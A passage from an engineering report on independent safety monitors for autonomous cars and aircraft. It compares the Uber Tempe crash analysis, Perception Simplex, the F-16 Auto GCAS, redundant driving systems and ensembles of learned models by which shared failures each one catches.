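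NTSB (2019) concluded, in draft findings it presented to the US Senate, that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy. In simulation, Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Earlier detection would therefore have helped less than the different emergency rules that Volvo's engineers had written, which called for braking immediately instead of waiting a second.

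Perception Simplex would probably not have prevented this crash, although Bansal and colleagues include it among the four that motivated their work. Uber's system tracked an object at the pedestrian's position until impact. Under the published rule, the monitor would have treated that object as detected and left the response to the driving system. A monitor that could help in such a case would have to check what the driving system is about to do as well as what it has detected.

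### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious F-16 student pilot in 2016, makes that kind of check. It has data on the aircraft's position and performance and a digital map of the terrain. It pulls up only at the last moment, at five times the force of gravity, and the pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from flying a working F-16 into the ground. DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

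These rescues are the best evidence that an automatic backup can save a fast-moving vehicle by taking control from its normal controller. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force required the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A system that often interrupted combat manoeuvres would be dangerous, and pilots would want to turn it off. Waiting until the last moment reduces needless interventions but requires an accurate model of how quickly the aircraft can climb. The published figures count only successes, so they do not show how often the system activated needlessly or failed to act.

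The primary controller in these cases was a human pilot, who might be unconscious or disoriented. The system's map and navigation data do not depend on the pilot's senses, so the system and the pilot share almost no causes of failure. A neural network that flew with the same map and navigation data would share many more with the system. The system's task is also easier than a car's in one respect, because the ground does not move.

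### Which shared failures does a monitor catch?

The table gives a verdict on each cause of shared failure for a monitor that uses no machine learning.

| What the controller and its primary safety layer share | Does the monitor catch the failure? |
|---|---|
| Training data or simulator | Yes, if the danger breaks one of its rules |
| Sensors or state estimate | Yes if the network misreads good data; only with its own sensor if the data is bad |
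| Physics | Only with its own measurements or a cautious limit |
| Requirements | Only if its designers listed the hazard themselves |
| Computer or clock | Only with its own |
| Actuators | Only if it acts before the damage |
| Nothing, but the controller keeps training | Only within the limits of a proven guarantee |

A geometric detector doesn't need training examples of winter coats or overturned trucks. It finds any solid object that is tall and wide enough, however unusual the object looks. This is the clearest advantage of a monitor that does not learn.

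Perception Simplex can correct a network that misreads a good lidar scan. But neither it nor Synergistic Simplex requires a separate lidar for the monitor, so a fault in a shared lidar could blind both layers. For camera-only cars, such as those in the Tesla investigation, a monitor with lidar or radar would help in glare. Radar would be the better choice in fog or dust, where lidar would help much less.

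Writing the monitor's code by hand does not protect against a wrong assumption about physics. The published speed limit for Perception Simplex assumes braking at 7.5 m/s². If a wet road reduced braking to 4 m/s² and the monitor still used the higher figure, a car travelling at the limit would hit a missed obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

**Requirements.** Volvo's system was useful in the Tempe simulation because its designers had planned for pedestrians in the road, with or without a crosswalk. A broad rule, such as braking for any solid object in the car's path, covers more unforeseen cases than a list of object categories. But no rule about solid objects will stop the car for a flooded underpass or a missing section of road.

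Shared failures of the computer, clock and actuators depend on how engineers arrange the hardware, not on how they write the monitor. If the brakes have already failed, the monitor needs another way to slow the car or must have limited its speed beforehand.

The lidar brake in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment used no machine learning and had its own sensor, yet it prevented a smaller share of crashes as the controller improved with training. A proven guarantee is more durable, because further training cannot make Perception Simplex miss a tall, stationary obstacle below its speed limit. But training could increase the share of crashes that involve moving traffic, which the guarantee does not cover. Developers therefore need to retest the monitor with each new version of the controller.

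### A second full driving system

A car maker could instead install a second complete driving system from another supplier. It could recognise pedestrians, predict how traffic will move, and steer as well as brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that systems with different inputs and algorithms can protect against design faults that identical copies would share.

A second driving system might also prevent more crashes overall than an obstacle monitor. Suppose that 40 of every 100 dangerous failures are missed stationary obstacles. A perfect obstacle monitor would prevent those 40 and leave 60. A second driving system that also failed in ten of the 100 situations would leave only ten, even if the two systems failed together far more often than chance would predict.

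That advantage is hard to use and to prove. When two complex systems disagree, the car has to decide which one to follow. If it always follows the one that brakes harder, it will brake for the false alarms of both. Choosing the better plan requires a reliable way to compare plans, which is the original problem. Engineers would also have to measure how often the two systems fail together, because neither is simple enough to argue that it has no faults. An obstacle monitor prevents fewer kinds of crash, but engineers can calculate in advance which ones.

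### Several different learned models

Training several neural networks and comparing their outputs is cheaper than building a second driving system. The networks can recognise things that geometric checks cannot detect, such as a cyclist who is about to turn. If the networks disagree, the car can slow down before any of them gives a dangerous command. This method needs no exact definition of an obstacle, and it can cover moving traffic, for which Perception Simplex offers no guarantee.

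Comparing the outputs of several networks works best when the networks make different mistakes. Networks that learn from the same recordings may all be wrong about something missing from those recordings, and their agreement would then look like confidence. The 2026 experiment with AI-written programs is a reason not to assume that a different model will make different mistakes, although it did not test driving networks. Using different sensors and recordings for each network should help more than using a different model.

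*Synergistic Simplex* notes that comparing networks can reveal unreliable outputs but cannot guarantee safety. Developers could measure the benefit of this comparison by running separately trained detectors on the same drives and counting the obstacles that all of them miss. They could then run a geometric detector on those drives and count how many of the missed obstacles it finds.

### Improving the driving system itself

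The Tempe crash is a strong argument for spending the money on the primary system rather than on a monitor. Uber later simulated the crash with improved software from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo's emergency system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before. A driving system that recognises a hazard early can slow the car gently, while a monitor that acts at the last moment has to brake hard and may still be too late.

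Uber could correct its main mistakes without a second detector. Its engineers made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

But Uber's engineers made these changes after the crash showed them what to look for. Before the crash, their cars had driven the same test route about 50,000 times without prompting these changes. Engineers also can't prove that a large neural network has no other dangerous gaps. Bansal and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast enough for every large case.

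Developers should therefore fix the failures they know about in the driving system, and judge a monitor by how well it handles those they have not found. Uber's test cars already had a monitor, Volvo's emergency braking. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept that braking on while its own system drove. To do this, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands.
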